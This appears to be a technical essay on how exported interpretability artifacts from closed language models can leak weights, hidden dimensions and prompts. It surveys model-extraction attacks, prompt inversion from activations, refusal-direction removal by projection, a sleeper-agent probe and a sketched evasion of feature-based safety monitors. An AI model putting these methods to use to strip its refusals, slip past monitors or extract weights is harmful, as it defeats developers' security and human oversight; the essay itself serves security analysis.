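# What exported interpretability artifacts reveal about a closed model's weights

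## What are these artifacts, and what could leak through them?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its architecture and its weights, which are often many billions of learned numbers, determine what it computes. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on their own machines and sell access through an interface. These models are called closed, unlike open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect.

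Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model between input and output. Their work produces objects such as recordings of internal states, small auxiliary networks, single vectors, and catalogues of concepts. An artifact is any such object that could leave the place where the developer keeps the weights, and a holder is a person who has an artifact but not the weights.

Outside evaluators, who test closed models for dangerous capabilities, want more than text, so what someone could do with an exported artifact has become a practical question. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (prompts and outputs), grey-box access (a limited view of the internals) and white-box access (everything, including the ability to retrain the model). It reports that companies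 often give evaluators only black-box access. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access, including the ability to steer the model from inside, when a model can recognise that it is being tested. An evaluator with that access still has to take results out of the secure environment, and exporting a chart of detector scores is very different from exporting the detector itself.

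### One token's path through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the hidden dimension, typically several thousand. That vector starts the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds something. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ computes

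$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving aside some rescaling between the steps. The attention step, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between tokens. Each attention head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets how much of the second token's value flows to the first. In "the bridge closed because it was icy", a head can bring information about the bridge to the position of "it".

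The other step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, treats each token separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

Each row of $W_1$ determines what one neuron responds to. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ transforms the result, for instance by setting negative numbers to zero, and the matching column of $W_2$ determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream vector to a standard length, giving a final state $g$, and multiplies $g$ by another matrix, $W$. The product $z = Wg$ contains one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

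Every intermediate vector along this path is an activation. Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of activation, and the difference matters a good deal for leaks. Inside the MLP, $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, so the individual axes are meaningful. The residual stream has no special axes, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the neighbouring matrices to fit gives a model that computes the same thing.

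### The artifacts

Stored activations are the least processed artifact. Researchers run texts through the model and save the vector $h_\ell$ for each token at a chosen layer $\ell$, so $N$ tokens yield a table of $N$ rows and $d$ columns, usually stored with the texts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that takes in an activation and rebuilds it from a few ingredients out of a very large set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed Anthropic model. For an activation $x$ the SAE computes

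$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{enc}_{i,\cdot}\cdot x + b^{enc}_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_{\cdot,i},$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ plus a penalty, $\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|W^{dec}_{\cdot,i}\|$, that pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. Each column of $W^{dec}$ is a direction in activation space, called a feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

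A transcoder looks almost the same on paper. It differs in its target: it takes the vector that enters an MLP and predicts the vector that comes out,

$$h^{out}_\ell \approx W_{out}\,z_\ell + b_{out}, \qquad z_\ell = \sigma(W_{in} h^{in}_\ell + b_{in}),$$

again with few entries of $z_\ell$ active (here $z_\ell$ stands for feature activations, not logits). An SAE describes a state of the model, whereas a transcoder imitates a piece of its computation. The imitation can come close to the original parts: in the later layers of open models, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found many transcoder features that nearly coincide with single MLP neurons. A cross-layer transcoder goes further and lets the features at layer $\ell$ contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers,

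$$\hat{h}^{out}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W^{\ell\to\ell'}_{out} z_\ell.$$

Researchers who swap all of a model's MLPs for such reconstructions, and leave its attention in place, call the result a replacement model.

A linear probe is tiny compared with these, with one weight per entry of the activation plus a constant. It computes $\hat{y} = s(w\cdot h_\ell + b)$, where $s$ turns the sum into a prediction such as "deceptive" or "honest". Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled activations. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well until a trigger appears in the prompt. To get $w$, MacDiarmid's group averaged the activations for prompts in which the assistant answers yes to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, then subtracted the average for prompts in which it answers no.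 The probe was fitted without any examples of the trigger, but it picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99% (50% is chance).

A steering vector is also a list of $d$ numbers, often built in the same way, as a difference between the average activations for two kinds of behaviour:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{wanted}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{unwanted}], \qquad \tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v.$$

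Adding $v$ with strength $\alpha$ while the model runs shifts what it writes. If the model refuses one set of prompts and answers the other, the difference is a refusal direction $r$, which an operator can remove by projection, $\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h\cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\,r$. A trained probe's weights can also serve as a steering vector, so a developer who exports a detector for some behaviour may also have exported a way to control it.

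Feature labels are plain text. A person or a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes down what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues labelled one feature "Golden Gate Bridge", printed excerpts chosen from its 20 most strongly activating texts, and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well such passages fit the label. The excerpts are also an exported artifact, because they reproduce text from the corpus the researchers ran through the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, related method that generates a written explanation directly from an activation.

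The numbers in these objects are either recorded vectors that the weights produced or the results of fitting or averaging such vectors. None of them is a copied weight. But anyone can immediately learn one architectural fact, $d$, by counting the entries of a residual-stream probe.

### Four harms

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates two motives for extracting a model: theft, where the attacker wants what they extract for its own value, and reconnaissance, where the attacker wants information that makes a later attack easier. Exported artifacts require a finer division.

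Someone who holds an artifact might use it to recover parameters, the actual numbers from the weights, or as extra training material for a different network that copies the model, which is called distillation. Both are theft in Jagielski and colleagues' sense. A developer who has ruled out parameter recovery has not ruled out distillation, because a copy can do similar work without sharing any weights with the original.

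Attacks on the deployed model are a separate risk. Barez and colleagues sketch two. In one, an attacker who knows the internal mechanism behind refusals writes requests that don't trigger it. In the other, an attacker who knows which features a safety monitor checks writes inputs that don't activate them. They present these as plausible scenarios and report no measurements. For such attacks, a few thousand numbers could matter more than a huge dictionary if the developer's safeguards rely on them.

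The remaining harm, disclosure, requires no contact with the model. An artifact might reveal what a model was trained on or hazardous knowledge it contains, most obviously through labels with example texts, which anyone can read. But it is easy to overestimate how much a label discloses, because it can show that a model represents a topic without revealing any of the details that would make the knowledge dangerous. Templeton and colleagues found features related to dangerous content, including bioweapons, and warned against reading much into the mere existence of such features.

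### Three grades of parameter recovery

"Stealing the weights" can mean several things, some much stronger than others. Exact recovery means obtaining every weight as the developer has it. Jagielski and colleagues explain why this is impossible from inputs and outputs alone for common kinds of network. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by some positive $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, as does reordering the neurons or adding a dead one. Many different sets of weights therefore produce identical behaviour, so nobody can determine from queries which set the developer has.

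Such an attacker can at best recover the weights up to symmetry, meaning except for changes of this harmless kind. For most thieves that is as good as the original. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this for one layer of commercial models. Their attack uses the equation $z = Wg$. The logit vector $z$ may have 100,000 entries, but $g$ has only $d$, so all logit vectors lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace. The attacker collects somewhat more than $d$ logit vectors, stacks them in a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each direction. The number of large singular values is the hidden dimension $d$. The same calculation gives $\tilde{W} = WG$, the true final matrix multiplied by an unknown $d \times d$ matrix $G$.

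Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole final matrix, up to an unknown linear mixing of the hidden dimensions, from two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under 20 dollars. They found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5-turbo for under 200 dollars. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. A published probe reveals the hidden dimension for free, because it has one entry per dimension.

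*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) shows how much an attacker can learn from logits alone. The final rescaling puts every $g$ on a sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid, and fitting that ellipsoid narrows the unknown mixing to a rotation. Logits can't determine that rotation, because rotating $g$ and counter-rotating $W$ leaves every logit the same. The attacker is much worse off one layer further down. In Khilar's toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom in an MLP's first matrix could change without altering any output, because no input ever pointed in the corresponding directions.

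Behavioural imitation is the weakest grade. Jagielski and colleagues split it into fidelity, where the copy gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes, and task accuracy, where the copy only has to perform the task as well as the original. Neither gives any information about the original's weights.

All these limits assume an attacker who sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Jagielski and colleagues note that functionally equivalent recovery becomes practical once that assumption fails, and cite a group that did it by measuring the power consumption of the chip running a network. Carlini and colleagues describe a similar result for attackers who can obtain a small network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to tiny changes. Artifacts also come from inside the model, so impossibility results for outsiders give a developer little reassurance about people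 who hold the artifacts. But the successes against small networks don't show that the same methods would work on a frontier model.

### What else the holder has

The same file can be nearly useless or dangerous, depending on how its holder can access the model. Someone with only text access can't apply a steering vector, because the interface doesn't accept activations. They can still read labels and try to turn them into prompts.

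Someone who has the full logits and the activations from the very end of the model, the vectors $g$, for the same tokens can recover the final matrix $W$ with no error beyond rounding. Logits alone determine $W$ only up to a rotation. If $d$ linearly independent activations form the columns of a matrix $A$ and the corresponding logits form the columns of $Z$, then $Z = WA$, so $W = ZA^{-1}$. This follows directly from Carlini and colleagues' equation and needs no experiment, but it recovers only that one layer.

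Some developers also publish an open-weight sibling of a closed model, as Google does with Gemma beside Gemini. A holder can experiment on the sibling without limit or supervision and then try the results on the closed model. This helps only if the two models represent things in similar ways. According to Barez and colleagues, the evidence that independently trained models converge on similar representations is fragile. But siblings may share data and methods, so that finding may not apply to them.

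If a service allows steering, someone who holds an exported vector can use it on the real model. Charnock and colleagues discuss interfaces that would let evaluators use tools like steering without access to the weights, and someone with a refusal direction could apply it through one of these. Steering access may also help an attacker recover the weights. Carlini and colleagues list reasons why older attacks, which recovered whole small networks, do not work on language models. One is that a language model accepts only tokens, so an attacker cannot change its input by tiny amounts. A service that adds arbitrary vectors to the residual stream would remove that obstacle, but the others (attention, model size and limited output precision) would remain. The link between steering access and weight recovery is an inference that no experiment has yet supported.

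Finally, the weights may leak later, and every earlier export would then fit the stolen model exactly. How much an export helps the thief depends on how much computation it took to make. Anyone with the weights can compute a refusal direction from two sets of prompts, so having an old copy saves very little. A labelled dictionary with millions of features would save a great deal of computation, and the developer cannot recall it once it has been exported.

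## Can weights or prompts be recovered from stored activations?

Anyone with a file of activations can recover a weight matrix by least squares if the file contains both the vectors that entered the matrix and the vectors that came out. The file can be small. Recorded vectors also almost always determine the text that produced them, but every method that recovers the text exactly requires a way to run the model.

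### Solving for a matrix

Suppose that for each of $N$ tokens the holder has the input $x_i$ and the output $y_i = Mx_i$ of some matrix $M$ with $n$ columns. Put the inputs side by side in a matrix $X$ and the outputs in a matrix $Y$, so that $Y = MX$. If $X$ has rank $n$, least squares gives

$$M = YX^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}.$$

Each row of $M$ has $n$ unknown entries, and each token supplies one equation for that row, so $n$ linearly independent inputs are enough. A bias adds one unknown per row and requires one more token. For $n = 4{,}096$, the inputs at 16 bits per number take $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 \times 2$ bytes, about 34 MB. The text that produces them could be as short as 3,000 English words. Solving the equations recovers the developer's own matrix up to rounding error, with no ambiguity from symmetry.

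The table works this out for a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, MLPs of 16,384 neurons and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Inputs in the file | Outputs in the file | Matrix exposed | Tokens needed | Storage, inputs + outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state $g$ | Logits | Output matrix $W$ | 4,096 | 34 MB + 819 MB |
| Rescaled residual stream entering the MLP | Neuron values before $\sigma$ | $W_1$ | 4,097 | 34 MB + 134 MB |
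| Neuron activations after $\sigma$ | MLP output | $W_2$ | 16,385 | 537 MB + 134 MB |

Someone who has the stored activations can sometimes calculate a missing set of values from the others. The MLP's output is the residual stream after the MLP minus the residual stream before it, so two neighbouring residual-stream recordings plus the neuron activations expose $W_2$. With a ReLU, a neuron that fires has the same value before and after $\sigma$, so they can solve for that neuron's row of $W_1$ using the tokens on which it fired. In the gated MLPs of many recent models, $W_2$ is still exposed, but the method for $W_1$ fails because each neuron multiplies two values computed separately from its input and the file contains only the product.

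A table of residual-stream vectors from one layer contains that layer's outputs but not the matching inputs. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet on this kind of data. Each vector is the sum of a token's embedding and everything the earlier layers added. If the texts come with the file, the holder knows the input tokens, but the nonlinear steps of the earlier layers lie between those tokens and the vectors, so the holder can't find the weights by solving a linear equation. The one exception is vectors recorded before the first layer. If the model adds no position information at that point, each vector is the token's embedding, which is an exact row of a weight matrix.

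The results above are derived, and the closest thing to a measurement of them comes from an attack on a small transformer block. In one stage of that attack, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) used the same formula to recover a 256 × 256 matrix from a block running in a 16-bit format, with a relative error of about 0.13%. The inputs were 64 complete sets of perpendicular vectors, chosen by the attackers, so the rounding errors averaged out. Activations from ordinary text are spread much less evenly across directions. When Carlini and colleagues measured GPT-2 Small, a 768-dimensional open model, its final states effectively filled only 757 dimensions. Least squares can't determine how a matrix acts on directions that the recorded text never reaches, and it is inaccurate on directions that the text barely reaches.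 This does little to protect the developer, because a thief who runs the copy on similar text will rarely need those directions.

### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream has no special axes, and it is worth seeing exactly what that does to the idea of stealing weights. Let $R$ be any $d \times d$ rotation, so that $R^\top R = I$. Multiply the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the residual stream by $R$ on the left, and multiply every matrix that reads from it by $R^\top$ on the right. Wherever the old model had $h$, the new one has $Rh$. A reading matrix $A$ then computes

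$$(AR^\top)(Rh) = Ah,$$

so the neurons, queries, keys and values are exactly what they were, and each layer adds $R$ times what it used to add. At the top, $(WR^\top)(Rg) = Wg$, and the logits are the same for every prompt. The rescaling steps cause no trouble, because they divide by the vector's length and a rotation preserves length. (If a rescaling step also has a learned factor for each coordinate, one first merges those factors into the next matrix.)

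For $d = 4{,}096$, the rotation has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, about 8.4 million. An outsider doesn't need them for practical purposes if all the recovered matrices are in the same rotated coordinates, because the rotated model gives the same answers and can be fine-tuned. But a single matrix with its own unknown rotation won't work with matrices from other sources. Attention heads have a similar freedom. Zheng and colleagues point out that one can multiply a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the change in its key matrix. They therefore try to recover the product of the query and key matrices, which is all the computation uses.

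Someone with a file of activations doesn't face the rotation problem, because the vectors are recorded in the developer's coordinates. A developer could apply a secret rotation before export, but that would not stop the holder from using least squares to steal the weights, because the rotated matrices they recover would run just as well.

### One layer through a public interface

The symmetry limits what an attacker with only logits can recover, and Carlini and colleagues came close to that limit in 2024. The interfaces they attacked did not return full logit vectors. OpenAI's gave log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they named. The researchers used a large bias to push four chosen tokens into the top five alongside a fixed reference token, then subtracted the bias to get those four logits relative to the reference. Repeating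 this across the vocabulary gave one complete logit vector. They needed only a stack of such vectors for the singular-value calculation, which gives the hidden dimension and, up to an unknown square matrix, the output matrix.

Carlini and colleagues found ada's hidden dimension, 1,024, for about 1 dollar and recovered its output matrix for about 4 dollars. For babbage, they found a hidden dimension of 2,048 for 2 dollars and recovered the matrix for 12 dollars. OpenAI checked the results. With the recovered and true matrices aligned as closely as possible, the typical error per entry was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for a random matrix on open models. Finding the hidden dimensions of two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo cost 200 and 800 dollars, and at OpenAI's request they did not publish those dimensions. They estimated that extracting those models' full output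 matrices would cost 2,000 and 8,000 dollars, and chose not to do so.

Carlini and colleagues proposed, among other remedies, refusing requests that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities, because the attack costs about ten times as much without the combination. Restrictions like this, and the changes that OpenAI and Google made, protect only the interface. A developer who exports full logit vectors for somewhat more than $d$ varied prompts gives away the same matrix without anyone sending a query. Adding noise helps only in part. In a toy model with 64 dimensions, Khilar could still determine the hidden dimension when the noise was as large as the logits, although the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise.

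Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method past the last layer, because everything below it is nonlinear.

### Deeper layers, with chosen inputs

Work that reaches deeper layers assumes more access. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) first showed that explaining a model can reveal it. The explanations were saliency maps, which show how strongly the output responds to each part of the input. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$, this gradient is $w$, so a single explanation is enough to recover the model.

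For a two-layer ReLU network, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i \max(A_i \cdot x, 0)$, the gradient is the sum of $w_iA_i$ over the active neurons. It stays constant until a neuron switches on or off, when it jumps by exactly $\pm w_i A_i$. Milli and colleagues found these jumps by binary search along a line, then worked out the signs. With $h$ neurons, they needed on the order of $h\log h$ queries regardless of the input dimension $d$, provided the neurons' weight vectors were linearly independent. An attacker who sees only outputs needs roughly $d$ times as many.

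Transformers resisted this kind of analysis until 2026, when several groups took them apart piece by piece. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, proved that an attacker who can submit any sequence of vectors can recover a single attention head that returns one number. The head has a score matrix $W$ and a value vector $v$. With a one-token input $x$, attention has nothing to choose between and the output is $x\cdot v$, so $d$ such queries give $v$. Next the attacker sends two tokens, $u + e_j$ followed by $e_j$, where $e_j$ has a one in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. With two tokens the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function $s(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and the output is

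$$y = v_j + s(u\cdot w_j)\,(u\cdot v),$$

where $w_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W$. Everything but $u \cdot w_j$ is known, and the sigmoid is invertible, so each query yields one linear equation for the column. The whole matrix takes on the order of $d^2$ queries, or $rd$ if it has low rank $r$. With several heads, different parameters can produce identical behaviour, and Bhattamishra and colleagues show that recovery then requires further assumptions.

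Two groups attacked feed-forward layers through their curvature. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, took gated MLPs out of real open-weight models. In such a block, each neuron $i$ takes two readings of the input and multiplies them:

$$y = \sum_i c_i\,\sigma(a_i\cdot x)\,(b_i\cdot x).$$

The gate row $a_i$ and the value row $b_i$ hold the weights for the neuron's two readings, and the vector $c_i$ holds the weights for what it writes. Shi and Fu estimated second derivatives from tiny changes to the input. Each neuron contributes a matrix built from its gate row alone, and this matrix recurs at different inputs, which reveals the row's direction up to sign. They then compared the block's responses to $x$ and $-x$. Half the difference between the responses doesn't depend on the gate row's sign, so it gives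 the row's length and the neuron's remaining weights, and half the sum then gives the sign.

The median error of the recovered block was below 0.001% on six layers of a Qwen model, tested in high-precision arithmetic with all 1,024 input coordinates and 128 of the outputs. For a complete Gemma block with 1,152 inputs and outputs, the median error was under 1%. When the target ran in the lower-precision formats typical of deployed models, median errors were between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no run reproduced every stored weight. Shi and Fu say the attack doesn't work through an ordinary interface, because nobody knows how to infer the block's outputs from the model's final outputs.

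In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) tested a similar idea on small image classifiers. With 8,193 queries to one feed-forward layer, they recovered its neurons' input directions with an average alignment above 0.91 (1 is perfect). They then fitted the layer's remaining weights and put the copy back into the classifier, which agreed with the original on more than 92% of images. Rounding the outputs or adding noise made the attack much less accurate, but using larger steps between inputs restored most of the accuracy. The attack needs $2d^2+1$ queries for each point where it measures curvature, where $d$ is the number of inputs to the layer, so a layer with 4,096 inputs would take about 34 million queries per point.

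Zheng and colleagues extract a complete transformer block, including attention, MLP, rescaling and residual connections. Their attacker sends the block sequences of vectors and sees only the output at the last token. One-token inputs and repeated tokens make the attention weights irrelevant, which exposes the combined effect of all the heads' value matrices. Subtracting that effect isolates the MLP. After recovering the MLP, the attacker works backwards through it to find what attention produced, then separates the heads. A final round of fitting adjusts all the recovered parts together. All 72 runs succeeded. The largest block had a hidden dimension of 256 and 1,049,088 weights, and extraction took about 270,000 to 330,000 queries depending on the number format. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 0.82% in the coarsest 16-bit format.

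This goes well beyond what anyone had achieved in 2024, but the blocks tested were still much simpler than a frontier model. They had random rather than trained weights and lacked positional encodings, which encode token order in a real transformer. Each experiment also used only one block. A layer with a hidden dimension of 4,096 typically has about 200 million weights, nearly 200 times as many as the largest block in the experiments, and a large model has dozens of layers. Zheng and colleagues describe a November 2026 method by Lin and colleagues that handles several layers. It uses the final residual-stream vector for every token, relies on 128-bit arithmetic and has worked only on small synthetic models.

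### What passive data lacks

The 2026 attacks on attention and MLPs all let the attacker choose which vectors to feed in. Someone who has only a file of stored activations can't choose. The file has no pairs of inputs that differ by a thousandth in one coordinate, and it is very unlikely to contain $-x$ for any $x$ in it. Bhattamishra and colleagues stress how much this matters even for one attention head, because the problem is elementary with chosen queries, while proofs for learning from random examples require strong assumptions about the data or the training. Someone with an MLP's inputs and outputs can still train a network to imitate that layer, and activations can serve as a training signal for a copy of the whole model, but neither method recovers the weights.

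I would not treat the distinction as absolute, though.

Zheng and colleagues found that estimating curvature from tiny input changes fails in 16-bit arithmetic. For gated MLPs, they therefore first trained a wider network on ordinary-sized inputs and outputs and used that network's curvature instead. Their inputs still covered the whole space and came in opposite pairs. It is not known whether the same step would work on activations from natural text. If so, passive files would be much closer to being vulnerable to these attacks.

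The passive holder has one advantage over the attackers. Much of the effort in the 2026 papers goes into getting around a nonlinear step, which is unnecessary if the activations were recorded on the right side of that step. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) is an intermediate case. It describes a recovery method in which several stages read hidden activations, gradients and the true weights of earlier layers, and it labels the result "assisted extraction" for that reason.

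A steering interface could let an evaluator choose the inputs, which stored activations don't allow. If the evaluator can set the residual stream to any vector at the entrance to a layer and read it at the exit, they have roughly the access that Zheng and colleagues assume, one layer at a time. This access puts the weights at much greater risk of recovery than a file of activations recorded at one site does.

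### Reading prompts back

Stored activations also carry information about the text that produced them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, with probability one, a transformer of the standard type gives different prompts different final vectors at the last token. Take two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, write $r(s;\theta)$ for the last token's vector under weights $\theta$, and let

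$$D(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2.$$

If the model's activation functions are smooth enough, $D$ is a real-analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which $D$ is not zero, so randomly drawn initial weights produce a collision with probability zero. They then show that gradient descent can't map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume, so the probability of a collision remains zero after training.

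The theorem concerns exact real numbers and sets no minimum distance between two vectors. Computers round, so different prompts could still produce vectors too close to tell apart. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this by running 100,000 prompts through several open models and comparing about 5 billion pairs. They counted any pair closer than $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They also added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. Storing the weights in 4 or 8 bits didn't produce any either.

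The SIPIT algorithm uses this to recover a prompt from the vectors for all its tokens at one layer. A token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so SIPIT can recover the prompt one token at a time. At each position, it runs candidate tokens through the model and keeps the one whose vector matches the stored vector. The number of trials is at most the prompt's length times the vocabulary size, and using gradients to choose candidates usually finds the right one much sooner. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's vectors in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. On 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SIPIT recovered all of 50 ten-token prompts while testing about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

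Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, instead adjusted a continuous vector until the model's response matched the recorded activations, then picked the nearest real token. Their method recovered 66.9% of ten-token web-text prompts exactly from GPT-2's last-layer vectors, and 97.5% when the search considered more candidates and ran for longer. SIPIT was faster and recovered all 100 prompts in a direct comparison. With the slower method, a wrong token leaves a mismatch that grows with every later position, so an attacker can tell a failed recovery from a successful one without knowing the original text.

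Both methods run the model at every step, and Słowikowski and Majewski list the weights, the tokenizer and the embedding matrix as requirements. For a closed model, that limits exact inversion to the developer, its insiders and anyone who later steals the weights. An outsider might also manage it with an interface that returns activations for any text, because the random-order version of SIPIT uses no gradients, only the vectors that candidate texts produce. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a 20-token prompt would take about a million queries on average. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, and it assumes that the interface's numerical noise stays below half the gap between the closest candidates' vectors.

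Someone with none of this access could still try to reconstruct the text approximately. Nikolaou and colleagues cite Morris and colleagues, who trained a separate network to turn a model's next-token probabilities back into text. They did this without the model's weights, and the results were imperfect. Someone who has some activations paired with their texts could train a similar decoder and apply it to activations whose texts the developer withheld. They could also try to translate the activations into the coordinates of an open model.

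Recovering prompts from activations reveals nothing new if the prompts came from a public corpus. The risk is in files made from customers' conversations or confidential test prompts, where a developer might remove the text and regard the vectors as anonymous. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the law should treat such vectors as the text itself. Keeping only the last token's vector for each prompt makes recovery harder, since SIPIT needs the vectors for all the tokens. According to the theorem, the last vector still identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of decoding it to future work.

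## How much of the model is in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary?

A developer who refuses to export stored activations might still export a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on them. The recipient would get the SAE's encoder, decoder and biases, but none of the activations. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to recover a model's weights from an SAE, so the evidence comes from how SAEs are trained and from experiments run for other purposes. This evidence suggests that an SAE's dictionary is mainly a lossy summary of the activations at one layer, although some of its directions roughly align with the model's weights.

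### Counting parameters

An SAE with $F$ features on a model with hidden dimension $d$ has $dF$ encoder weights and $dF$ decoder weights, plus a comparatively tiny number of biases. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model. The smallest have 16,384 features. The model's hidden dimension is 2,304, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes, so each of these SAEs has

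$$2 \times 2{,}304 \times 16{,}384 \approx 75.5 \text{ million}$$

parameters, near 3% of the model's 2.6 billion.

Other suites have more parameters than the models they describe. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 features on each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, whose hidden dimension is 4,096. Together these SAEs have $36 \times 2 \times 4{,}096 \times 65{,}536$, or about 19.3 billion, parameters, more than twice as many as the model. The release includes two such sets. Google DeepMind (2025) reports training more than 1 trillion parameters for Gemma Scope 2, a suite for models with at most 27 billion.

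A file's size sets an upper limit on how much it can contain. The small Gemma SAE has too few bits to hold a copy of the whole model at the same precision, but enough to hold any one of the model's MLPs, which have about 64 million weights each. For Qwen3-8B, the limit doesn't rule out even a full copy of the model. Size sets no lower limit, because a file of 19.3 billion random numbers would be just as large and contain nothing about the model.

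### What the dictionary depends on

An SAE is trained on the activations at one site while the model processes one corpus. Training minimises an average over those activations, so the model's weights affect the dictionary only through the activations' distribution, $P$. Two models that produced the same activations on the corpus would yield the same dictionary if training started from the same random seed. The dictionary therefore can't contain more information about the weights than the activations do, and it usually contains far less. The 16,384-feature Gemma SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, so 75.5 million parameters summarise about 9 trillion activation values.

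The layers above the site have no effect on the activations there. Unless the SAE was trained to preserve the model's final predictions, a developer could overwrite those layers with random numbers, train the SAE again and get an identical dictionary. The layers below do shape $P$, but the dictionary lacks the pairs of inputs and outputs that the least-squares attack on stored activations needs. A dictionary for every layer doesn't supply these pairs either. The Qwen Team trained each SAE separately, so the dictionaries for layers 10 and 11 describe two sets of vectors but don't record which vector in the first set became which vector in the second.

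A pruning experiment gives some idea of how loosely a dictionary constrains the weights. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) set half the weights in the linear layers of Gemma 3 1B to zero using Wanda, a method that spares large weights with active inputs. The pruned model was useless, with its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rising from 64 to 34,020. But Google DeepMind's SAE for the original model still rebuilt the pruned model's activations, missing 2.4% of their variance, compared with 1.1% for the original model.

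Those percentages overstate how well the SAE fits, because a few extremely large activations account for much of the variance in this model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that the unexplained share of variance roughly doubles when the measurement covers only content tokens. The pruning experiment also doesn't show that training an SAE on the pruned model would produce the same dictionary. Still, one dictionary fits a working model and a broken one almost equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence about the model's particular weights.

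### What the holder can read off

The length of a decoder column is the model's hidden dimension, which developers have treated as a secret. A comparison in *Llama Scope* (2024) gives the number of features in the SAEs for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet but marks the ratio of features to hidden dimension as proprietary. Anyone with one of those dictionaries could calculate the ratio from the dictionary's dimensions.

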